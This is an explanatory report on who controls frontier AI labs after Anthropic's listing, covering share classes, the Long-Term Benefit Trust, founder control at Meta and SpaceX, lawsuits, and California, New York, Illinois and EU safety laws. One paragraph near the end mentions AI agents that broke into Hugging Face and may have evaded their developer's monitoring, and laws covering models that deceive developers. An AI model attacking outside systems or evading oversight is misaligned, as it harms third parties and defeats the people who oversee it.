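| A | The public, co-founders, employees and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| N | Google, Amazon and a charitable fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
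| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The number of votes attached to the Class F share adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the total, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, which worked from the final prospectus. If Class A shareholders could cast 10 billion votes, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 12.05 billion. The company can therefore sell any amount of stock without reducing the founders' voting power.

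Each of the seven co-founders, including CEO Dario Amodei, has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, and a majority normally decides. If there is no majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. This is the only situation in which the public's votes could settle a general matter.

The founders control much more of Anthropic than they own. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company.

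Google and Amazon also have less influence than their investments would suggest, because Class N shares carry no vote until their owner sells them to someone unrelated. The charitable fund's shares have no vote either. Class E appears to make up for this for staff, since thezvi found that employees' special votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who gives stock away therefore keeps some say over the matters on which Class E can vote.

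The founders' control ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. The company takes back the Class F share, without paying for it, only after another 450 days. Four of the seven founders could leave without affecting the 50.1%, and any two of the remaining three could then decide how to use it. Winding up Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

When Class F ends, Class E expires too, and Class A holders gain control of the general votes. The board will still be hard for them to change. According to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster KSL, it will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once used this system to deter hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned it. The trust keeps its right to appoint directors for as long as the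 Class T share exists.

### Who can end the trust's rights

Changing the trust has never required the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic described a "failsafe" that let sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change it without that consent. The charter of that period set the size of these supermajorities, which rose as the trust gained power. Until the listing, a change also needed the support of 75% of the board. Once the trust had elected three of the five directors, at least two of those three would therefore have had to support any reduction in its powers.

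| Period | Votes needed from separate groups | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares sold in an early funding round, and of other investors' voting preferred shares | 75% of all votes |
| From November 2025 until the listing | 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the Series A shares and 75% of other investors' voting preferred shares | 85% of all votes |
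| Since the listing | All seven co-founders, and a majority of shareholders with voting rights | None reported |

The rule in the last row of the table now applies, as HeadTopics reported at the time of the listing. The earlier formulas no longer fit the company because they depended on preferred shares, and all five current share classes are common stock. Accounts that describe a supermajority of investors as the threat to the trust are therefore out of date. Investors cannot end the trust on their own, however many shares they buy, because any one of the seven founders can refuse.

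The trust is more vulnerable to the founders. thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. This implies that the 50.1% attached to Class F is not enough to supply the second majority, because otherwise the founders' agreement would guarantee it. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, or about 15% at the IPO valuation. Even with the founders' stock, they would probably fall short of a majority without the extra votes in Class E or support from other shareholders.

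Delaware law may provide one more obstacle, because a company's board normally has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. Directors loyal to the trust could refuse to propose one. Their refusal would have no effect if the charter already lets the two votes end the trust's rights automatically.

According to KSL, Anthropic's rules would still require its directors to follow the company's public benefit provisions if the Class T share passed from the trust to someone with no commitment to that purpose. But the directors would then have only the weak duty that applies to any PBC, which the founders thought inadequate in 2023.

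### Electing a director

The trust alone fills three of the board's seven seats. If one of its directors retires, the trustees choose the successor.

Shareholders fill another three board seats, which in practice means that the founders do. Even if every holder of Class A shares voted against a nominee, she would win with the support of four founders, because the Class F share would then carry 50.1% of the votes. The 2023 design gave investors who had bought shares in the Series C funding round or later a director of their own, but the founders' votes now decide all three seats.

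The seventh director can break a tie between the other six. The trust nominates this director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and any removal, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders are likely to control the committee. Anthropic has used its controlled-company exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and the CEO's sister, to the committee.

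The trust can therefore be sure of electing only three of the seven directors. It elects four, as is commonly stated, only when the committee agrees with its fourth choice. If they could not agree on a replacement for the seventh director, the seat might stay empty and leave the board evenly divided. Anthropic's March 2025 charter gave the CEO a second vote to break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest. If that clause survived the listing, an empty seat would favour management.

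Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who has studied mission guardians, said the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing the company's governance, according to DT Next. He is probably right about ordinary years, when trustees and founders are likely to agree on sensible candidates, but in a serious dispute between them, the seventh director could decide the outcome.

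### Removing the CEO

Only the board can dismiss Dario Amodei, and it would need four votes if all seven directors took part. If the trustees lost confidence in him, for example because he had misled the board about a safety test, they could raise this with the three directors they appointed and replace any who would not act. They would still need a fourth vote, from the jointly chosen director or one the founders elected.

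Amodei has only one of the seven votes at Founder LLC, so four other founders who opposed him could use the Class F share to replace the directors that shareholders elect. Elon Musk does not face this risk at SpaceX because he owns nearly all the shares whose holders can vote to remove him.

If the founders backed Amodei, they could try to end the trust before it found a fourth vote, or afterwards to reverse the decision. They would need support from employees or other shareholders, and all seven would have to agree, so a single founder who thought the trustees were right could block the attempt. The structure protects Amodei well against the trust alone, but poorly if a majority of his co-founders side with it.

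The formal votes might matter less than how staff react, as was the case at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did then. Non-founders could sell no more than 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

### Stopping a model release

In the earlier example, a model failed a safety test over attacks on power grids, with a $500 million contract at stake. At Anthropic, managers would make the first decision. Under the October 2024 version of the company's safety framework, which it has since rewritten, the CEO and a designated safety officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. They had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead, but did not need permission from either.

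The trustees could object, and the directors might listen, because part of the trust's role is to advise the company. But Libnanews noted that the trust doesn't direct daily activities or set strategy in place of the board. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it has no power to halt a release.

The board could order a delay by four votes of seven, since managers work under its authority. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee and could bring the failed test to the other directors. If the board refused to act, the trust could replace its three directors and try again, but by then the model might be in use. Anthropic could still withdraw the model to limit further harm, but this wouldn't undo any attack that had already happened.

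Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, explained why the trust's power is fragile in an NPR report republished by HeadTopics. If trustees wanted another couple of months of tests on an advanced model, he said, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". The founders and employees would need a strong reason to take such a public step over one delay. Even so, the possibility might lead trustees to object only when they were confident of winning.

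Kevin Frazier saw no explicit requirement in Anthropic's IPO filing for managers to defer to the board, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wrote that the filing does show who can pause a release. Both may be right, because directors can have the authority to stop a release even if managers don't have to ask them first.

### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus describes the structure's aim as balancing the same interests that the law already requires directors of any public benefit corporation to balance. Anthropic's directors may put the mission first but have not promised to, whereas OpenAI's directors must disregard profit on safety questions.

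Anthropic warned investors that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that the first group's votes do not depend on its economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company added that the structure could obstruct a merger, a takeover bid or an attempt to remove directors, and that it has no direct precedent among public companies.

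The company wrote that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers did not act responsibly. It gave no assurance that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought that these warnings were too mild. In his view Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI systems as fairly routine, and played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also took from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow the pace of development only if the whole industry did. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, expected more of it. According to DT Next, he said that the company would choose safety over profit. Underwood knows the people involved,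 but he was making a prediction, and the prospectus gives investors no matching commitment.

The company's plans also make a long delay expensive. thezvi reported that Anthropic's central strategy is recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He estimated its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anissa Gardizy of The Wall Street Journal, whom he quotes, counted around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. They include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

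Spread evenly, the $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, but it earned $16.8 billion of that in the last three months, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. It also held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing brought in more. Anthropic could easily afford to lose a $500 million contract, but a year without new models would strain its finances much more, because customers could leave while the bills continued. Google and Amazon have no votes in the company, but these contracts give Anthropic's managers a strong reason to keep revenue growing.

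### Objections and the company's reasons

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long opposed structures that give founders more votes than their money would buy. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, said the council would "wait and see" how Anthropic's structure works, but warned that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". That is accurate for general shareholder votes, but the trust's three guaranteed directors limit what the founders can do on the board, as long as the trust exists.

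Anthropic says in its filing, quoted by KSL, that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company has also long worried about authoritarian or malicious people gaining control of AI, and a hostile bidder cannot buy the Class F share on the stock market. These are reasons to insulate the company from investors, but they don't explain why the founders needed a say over the trust's fourth director, since an outsider could not have chosen that director anyway.

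The founders own shares, so they have some of the same motives as other shareholders. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which means a founder with $20 billion would keep $4 billion. This reduces the personal reward for a risky release but doesn't remove it. The company has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to the charitable fund, and a founder who cares about the causes these donations will support may also want the share price to rise.

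A second objection is that the trustees lack expertise in AI safety. thezvi called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Under the 2023 design, the trustees were supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but Christiano, the AI safety specialist among the first five, left within a year. DT Next described the present group as experts in economics, science and global health. Choosing directors depends partly on judging character and independence, and Bernanke and Shah have experience doing that. But trustees who cannot assess a disputed safety test themselves will struggle to tell when their directors are failing, and may have to rely on the company's account of the test.

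Anthropic gave the trust no veto over releases because it wanted the board to make the important decisions, with most directors answering to the trust, and thought that a young company needed simple governance. It also called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. This design suits gradual problems, such as a management team that neglects security for several years, because the trustees have time to change the board. They may not have that time before a dangerous release, which managers may need only days to complete.

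## What holds a lab to account when it has no mission body?

Google, Meta and SpaceX develop AI inside ordinary companies. No charity or trust appoints their directors, and the founders have enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Other shareholders can sell their shares or, within limits, sue. Public authorities can also sue, and they have obtained much larger changes at Meta than investors have.

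### The founders' votes

The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX hold shares that carry ten votes each. Before the 2026 annual meetings, Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 52.9% at Alphabet, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, put the founders' share of each of these two companies' economic value at less than 20%. SpaceX's listing was due to leave Elon Musk with 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*.

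At Meta's shareholder meeting in May 2026, holders of Class A shares had about 1.76 billion votes. Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and nearly all belong to Zuckerberg, had 3.42 billion. If every Class A holder at the meeting had opposed one of his board nominees, the nominee would still have won by almost two to one.

Musk's share of the votes could grow even if he buys no more shares. Sen, Kerber and McGee reported that SpaceX's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when their owner sells them, so each insider who sells increases the remaining holders' share of the votes. Only Musk, his family and certain related entities can receive new ten-vote shares.

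Investors who dislike these terms can refuse to buy. On 13 May 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California Public Employees' Retirement System wrote to SpaceX with six objections, including to the super-voting shares, the limits on removing Musk and the barriers to lawsuits (The Texas Lawbook). Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's filing then adopted the controlled-company status and compulsory arbitration the funds had warned about. Other investors still bought the shares in June.

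Investors who sell their shares put pressure on a founder by lowering the share price. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and receives no new share awards, so a lower price hurts him mainly by reducing the value of the stock he already owns. It restricts the company less, because Meta made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), and can pay for much of its AI work without selling shares. OpenAI has depended much more on new investors, who could therefore demand changes to its structure.

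### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. It agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal but never published the members' names. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had considered a structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build.

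Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's leaders had little leverage because they had already sold the company and relied on Google's money. In 2019, Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The leaders could threaten to leave, but they had no votes to block the merger. Anthropic's founders created their trust while they still controlled the company, which is probably the main reason they succeeded where DeepMind's leaders did not.

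An earlier experiment with outside review at DeepMind also depended on the lab's parent company. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals and publish their criticisms. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team.

### xAI, SpaceX and the right to sue

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Delaware law doesn't require an outside assessment or a published report.

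xAI gave up this status on 9 May 2024. It made no announcement, and its own lawyers still described it as a PBC in a court case a year later. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* noted that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was under way at the time. Since courts rarely second-guess how a PBC's directors balance competing interests, xAI's directors probably gained little freedom from the change. The public lost its claim to a yearly report.

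xAI's owner, SpaceX, has also made it hard for shareholders to sue. Even a group that owns the 3% of its stock required to sue on the company's behalf would face a 2025 Texas statute that protects directors of listed companies unless the plaintiff proves fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

Investors who say that SpaceX misled them can bring their own claim without holding 3% of its shares, but the company's arbitration terms still apply. Those terms ban class actions and, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026), also ban jury trials and the combining of similar cases. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that the terms may discourage litigation.

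Suppose that 10,000 investors each lose $3,000 because of a false statement about the safety of an AI model. In a class action, one law firm could pursue the whole $30 million for them. If they had to sue separately, almost none of them would spend more than $3,000 on lawyers to recover $3,000, so SpaceX might never have to defend the statement. Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO governance structure raises shareholder accountability risks* reports that some legal experts expect challenges to the restrictions, but investors would have to bring those challenges too. The restrictions do not bind the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state attorney general.

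### Meta's shareholders sue over privacy

Meta is still a Delaware company, and its shareholders have shown how much a lawsuit can achieve against a founder they cannot outvote. In March 2018, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating whether Facebook, as Meta was then called, had broken a privacy order it accepted in 2012. The investigation came after the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica secretly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In April, a shareholder, Karen Sbriglio, sued Zuckerberg and other directors on the company's behalf.

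The board agreed in June 2019 to pay the FTC $5 billion and accept 20 years of new restrictions. The shareholders argued that the directors should repay this and other costs because they had failed in their oversight duty. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), three of the shareholders first had to go to court to inspect the company's records. They obtained nearly 34,000 pages, and in 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the main claims. The plaintiffs later questioned 27 witnesses, including Zuckerberg.

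The trial began on 16 July 2025 and ended the next morning with an agreement to settle, which spared Zuckerberg from testifying in open court. The case was the first about the duty of oversight to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

The defendants agreed to pay Meta $190 million, about 2% of the $8 billion the shareholders had sought and less than Meta's average daily operating profit in 2025. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reported that the directors' insurance covered the settlement and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of it. The defendants denied wrongdoing and said that Facebook had robust privacy protections and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived it.

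The changes to Meta's rules may matter more than the money. Zuckerberg could previously decide whether another director had a conflict of interest. Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025), the lead independent director now makes that assessment, and a board committee settles disagreements. Managers must also give a board committee a quarterly summary of privacy problems that whistleblowers have reported. Zuckerberg can still replace any of these directors, but he has lost a formal power that no shareholder vote could have taken from him.

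Meta also acknowledged that the suit was "a significant factor" in its appointment of several new independent directors, as PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures* reported. That wording may overstate the suit's influence, because the two sides negotiated it and the plaintiffs' lawyers could use it to justify their fee.

Investors therefore brought about the new conflict rules, while the FTC had already obtained the large payment and the restrictions on Meta's business. The investors also relied on the FTC's work, since most of the loss they wanted the directors to repay was the cost of the FTC settlement. Under Texas's 3% rule, they would have needed about $45 billion of Meta stock, at the company's 2026 value, to bring the case.

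### How Meta's other shareholders voted

Shareholders voted on ten proposals at Meta's 2026 meeting, and all of them failed. The published totals combine Zuckerberg's votes with everyone else's, but Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how the others voted. The proposal to give every share one vote received 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against. If all 3.42 billion Class B votes were cast against it, then only about 0.22 billion Class A votes were, and 85% of Class A votes supported it.

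| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Estimated support among Class A votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give every share one vote | 26% | 85% |
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10% | 33% |
| Assess the data-protection risks of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

The estimates are upper limits, because if any Class B votes were not cast against a proposal, its support among Class A holders would be lower than estimated.

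Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal for equal voting rights, which the other shareholders overwhelmingly supported. But the proposals on AI and child safety would have lost even if every share had carried one vote. Meta's board had opposed the AI data report as unnecessary, saying that its audit and privacy committee already oversaw the subject. Most independent shareholders evidently agreed or did not care enough to object.

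Results elsewhere were similar. Glass Lewis found that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 7.6% of the votes in 2026, down from 21.4% in 2024. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI received 3.7%. Excluding the founders' votes, its support would still be below 10%. Glass Lewis thought investors were reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Some investors may also see little point in studying a proposal that the founders can defeat.

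Other child safety proposals have attracted more support. In PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta*, the sponsors of the pay proposal said that earlier ones had won up to 60% of the independent vote. The low vote in 2026 may therefore reflect doubts about tying pay to safety more than indifference to children. But Meta had not adopted the sponsors' idea after the earlier votes either, and its managers were not obliged to, since even a majority vote on such proposals is usually only advisory.

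### The child-safety settlement

Three months after that meeting, Meta accepted far more than the shareholders had asked for. A group of states sued the company in 2023, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, misled the public about the dangers and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the parties announced a settlement on 26 August. The judge approved it within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

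Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. It must also hide like counts from them and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) adds that an independent auditor will have extensive access to the company and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

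The states put the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, while Meta put it at about $18 billion. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) breaks Meta's figure into $12.7 billion for the states and $5.3 billion that depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. If those rivals and Snap join, the daily limit for teenagers will also fall to one hour. These conditions reduce the disadvantage of being the first company to become safer, which AI developers often cite as a reason not to slow down alone.

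Even $17 billion is only about $1.7 billion a year, or 2% of Meta's 2025 operating profit. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR it was "hardly a body blow". She thought some of the changes to the platforms would have been hard to obtain through legislation.

There is strong evidence that public authorities brought about these changes. Meta settled in the second week of the trial, after former employee Arturo Béjar testified that the company's own studies found more harm to young users than it admitted publicly. The day before the announcement, the states had questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about a safety feature that few teenagers used. Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026) attributed Meta's decision to the trial evidence and to pending legislation in California. The campaign group had backed tougher rules, but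 the timing supports its account.

Shareholders may have helped by keeping the subject in the news. The pay proposal's sponsors held about 0.05% of Meta, or $800 million of stock according to PR Newswire (2026), and could not threaten Zuckerberg with anything comparable to a verdict.

### A Chinese developer with public shareholders

Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops the GLM models, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its directors have to satisfy both public shareholders and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Companies owned by local governments, including those of Hangzhou and Zhuhai, invested in Zhipu in 2025, so some parts of the Chinese state have invested in the company while another part regulates it.

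Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Before offering a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with large sets of questions, many politically sensitive. The regulator can therefore hold back a public release, a power that no American agency has over AI models in general. It uses this power largely to control political content, which may do little to prevent a cyberattack or an accident.

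Hong Kong requires a company's prospectus to disclose material risks, including regulatory ones. This warns investors that they may lose money if the regulator intervenes, but gives them no way to stop it. The ride-hailing company Didi is an example of such intervention. It listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although the regulator had reportedly suggested a delay. Within a week, the regulator had opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The share price collapsed, and shareholders voted the next year to leave the exchange, but they had no vote on whether Didi complied with the regulator. The regulator then fined the company about $1.2 billion.

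### Missing and stronger checks

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, nobody can appoint or remove directors on the public's behalf. None of the three has a body like OpenAI's safety committee that can halt a release against the founders' wishes, and shareholders could not vote to create one without the founders' support.

This gap matters most when a model is dangerous but lawful. The FTC could act against Meta because the company had accepted a privacy order, and the states relied on existing consumer and children's privacy laws. The states' case also took nearly three years and the shareholders' suit seven, while a company can release a model in days. A mission body can act before any harm or legal violation, although the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust have yet to show publicly that they would do so against management's wishes.

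Meta faces some checks that are stronger than those in OpenAI's agreement with California. Its auditor can report directly to the attorneys general, and Meta risks being held in contempt of court if it disobeys the judge's order. OpenAI's agreement provides for no outside auditor and no fines. Meta's wealth also makes the threat of damages more credible. These differences come from Meta's size and the lawsuits against it, so a company with a mission body could face the same checks if a court ordered them.

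Founder control can also protect a cautious decision. If Zuckerberg or Musk wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, other shareholders could not vote him out for it, and at SpaceX they would struggle even to sue. Anthropic's founders have similar protection from the market, but the trust can appoint directors who question a decision to go ahead with a model. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder chooses the people who would have to question such a decision.

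## What can regulators require, and does it reach the board?

American states can require an AI company to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious accidents. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale. Most of these duties fall on the company as a whole, which usually decides whether its directors or managers carry them out. Few of the laws require anyone to tell the board when something goes wrong.

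### Safety rules that the company writes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company tests for these risks and reviews the results when it decides to release a model.

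SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition would probably exclude the earlier example of a model that helps people break into a power grid, because people would be directing the attack.

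Suppose instead that the test showed the model could attack a grid on its own, and that the company's framework forbade its release. Releasing it would break the law, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million contract, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The fine would hardly deter a company that cared only about money, but directors who knowingly approved the release would also risk a shareholder lawsuit for disloyalty.

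The company can also change the framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so a weaker rule could take effect before the public learns of it. It must publish a report on each new model by the day of release, but it does not have to wait for an official to read the report before releasing the model.

SB 53 reaches directors most directly through employees' reports. Large developers must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Directors who read such a warning and consciously ignored it could face an oversight claim. The same employees can also report to the attorney general or a federal authority, and SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate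 against them.

### Reporting an accident

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will set a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

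Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. An event counts if someone dies or is injured because of stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm. It also counts if a model deceives its developer in a way that undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

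The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if it met the law's standard for deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents attacked an outside company without deceiving their developer. Even if the agents also evaded OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI and the state could dispute whether they did so outside a test meant to provoke that behavior. An attack on another company's computers can therefore be serious enough for the state to sue over even when it is unclear whether the developer had to report it.

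New York will also require large developers to file an ownership statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. An unlisted company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, so OpenAI would have to name its foundation and Microsoft. For a listed company the threshold is 50%. If that refers to economic ownership, Anthropic and Meta may have nobody to name, even though their founders have most of the votes. The filings could therefore show who profits from a company but not who controls it.

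A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive the filings. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act dropped the outside audit requirement and whistleblower protection found in earlier drafts.

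### Outside audits in Illinois

California and New York mostly rely on companies to describe their own compliance. Illinois will add "independent verification", which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls a significant new requirement. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

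The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" from 2028. One chamber passed this version before the governor signed the act. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever documents the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of published ones. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

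The auditor must assess whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The report may reveal that a company ignored its own framework, but a company with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

The audit clause does not require the auditor to report to the board. At a listed American company, a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the firm that audits the accounts, so managers cannot easily keep bad news from the directors. An AI company could voluntarily give its safety auditor the same access to directors.

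### Testing, restrictions and fines in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", evaluate their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

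European fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The $1.8 billion fine in the earlier example was this maximum. It is 1,800 times California's maximum for one violation, but delay would still have cost the company more. The power to restrict a model matters more than the fine, because a company cannot pay to keep selling the model. However, a European restriction would not stop sales elsewhere.

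The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, also covers internal organisation. Signatories must assign oversight of systemic risk to the "management body" in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body, such as a risk or audit committee of the board. "Management body" is the EU's term for the people who direct and supervise a company. The code makes senior executives responsible for managing the risk and expects the management body to check that the people with these jobs have adequate resources.

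The foundation's Safety and Security Committee could perform this oversight role at OpenAI, as could the board's safety and risk committee at Anthropic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it can show compliance another way.

The code does not change who has the right to appoint directors, so Elon Musk could still replace any member of a SpaceX risk committee who objected to a release. The Commission could penalise the company for inadequate safety measures, but it could not stop him from replacing a particular director.

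### Which laws are in force

| Law | Main duty | Role of the board | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Directors receive staff reports of danger every quarter | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but report within 72 hours; file a statement of ownership | No specific duty to inform directors | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
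| Illinois's act | Similar, with an annual outside audit from 2028 | Audit covers the authority of senior safety staff | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Code asks a supervisory body to oversee risk | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

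No federal law had overridden the state laws by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy under which a federal scheme would override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) points out that neither measure is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law.

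Federal pressure may still have mattered in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

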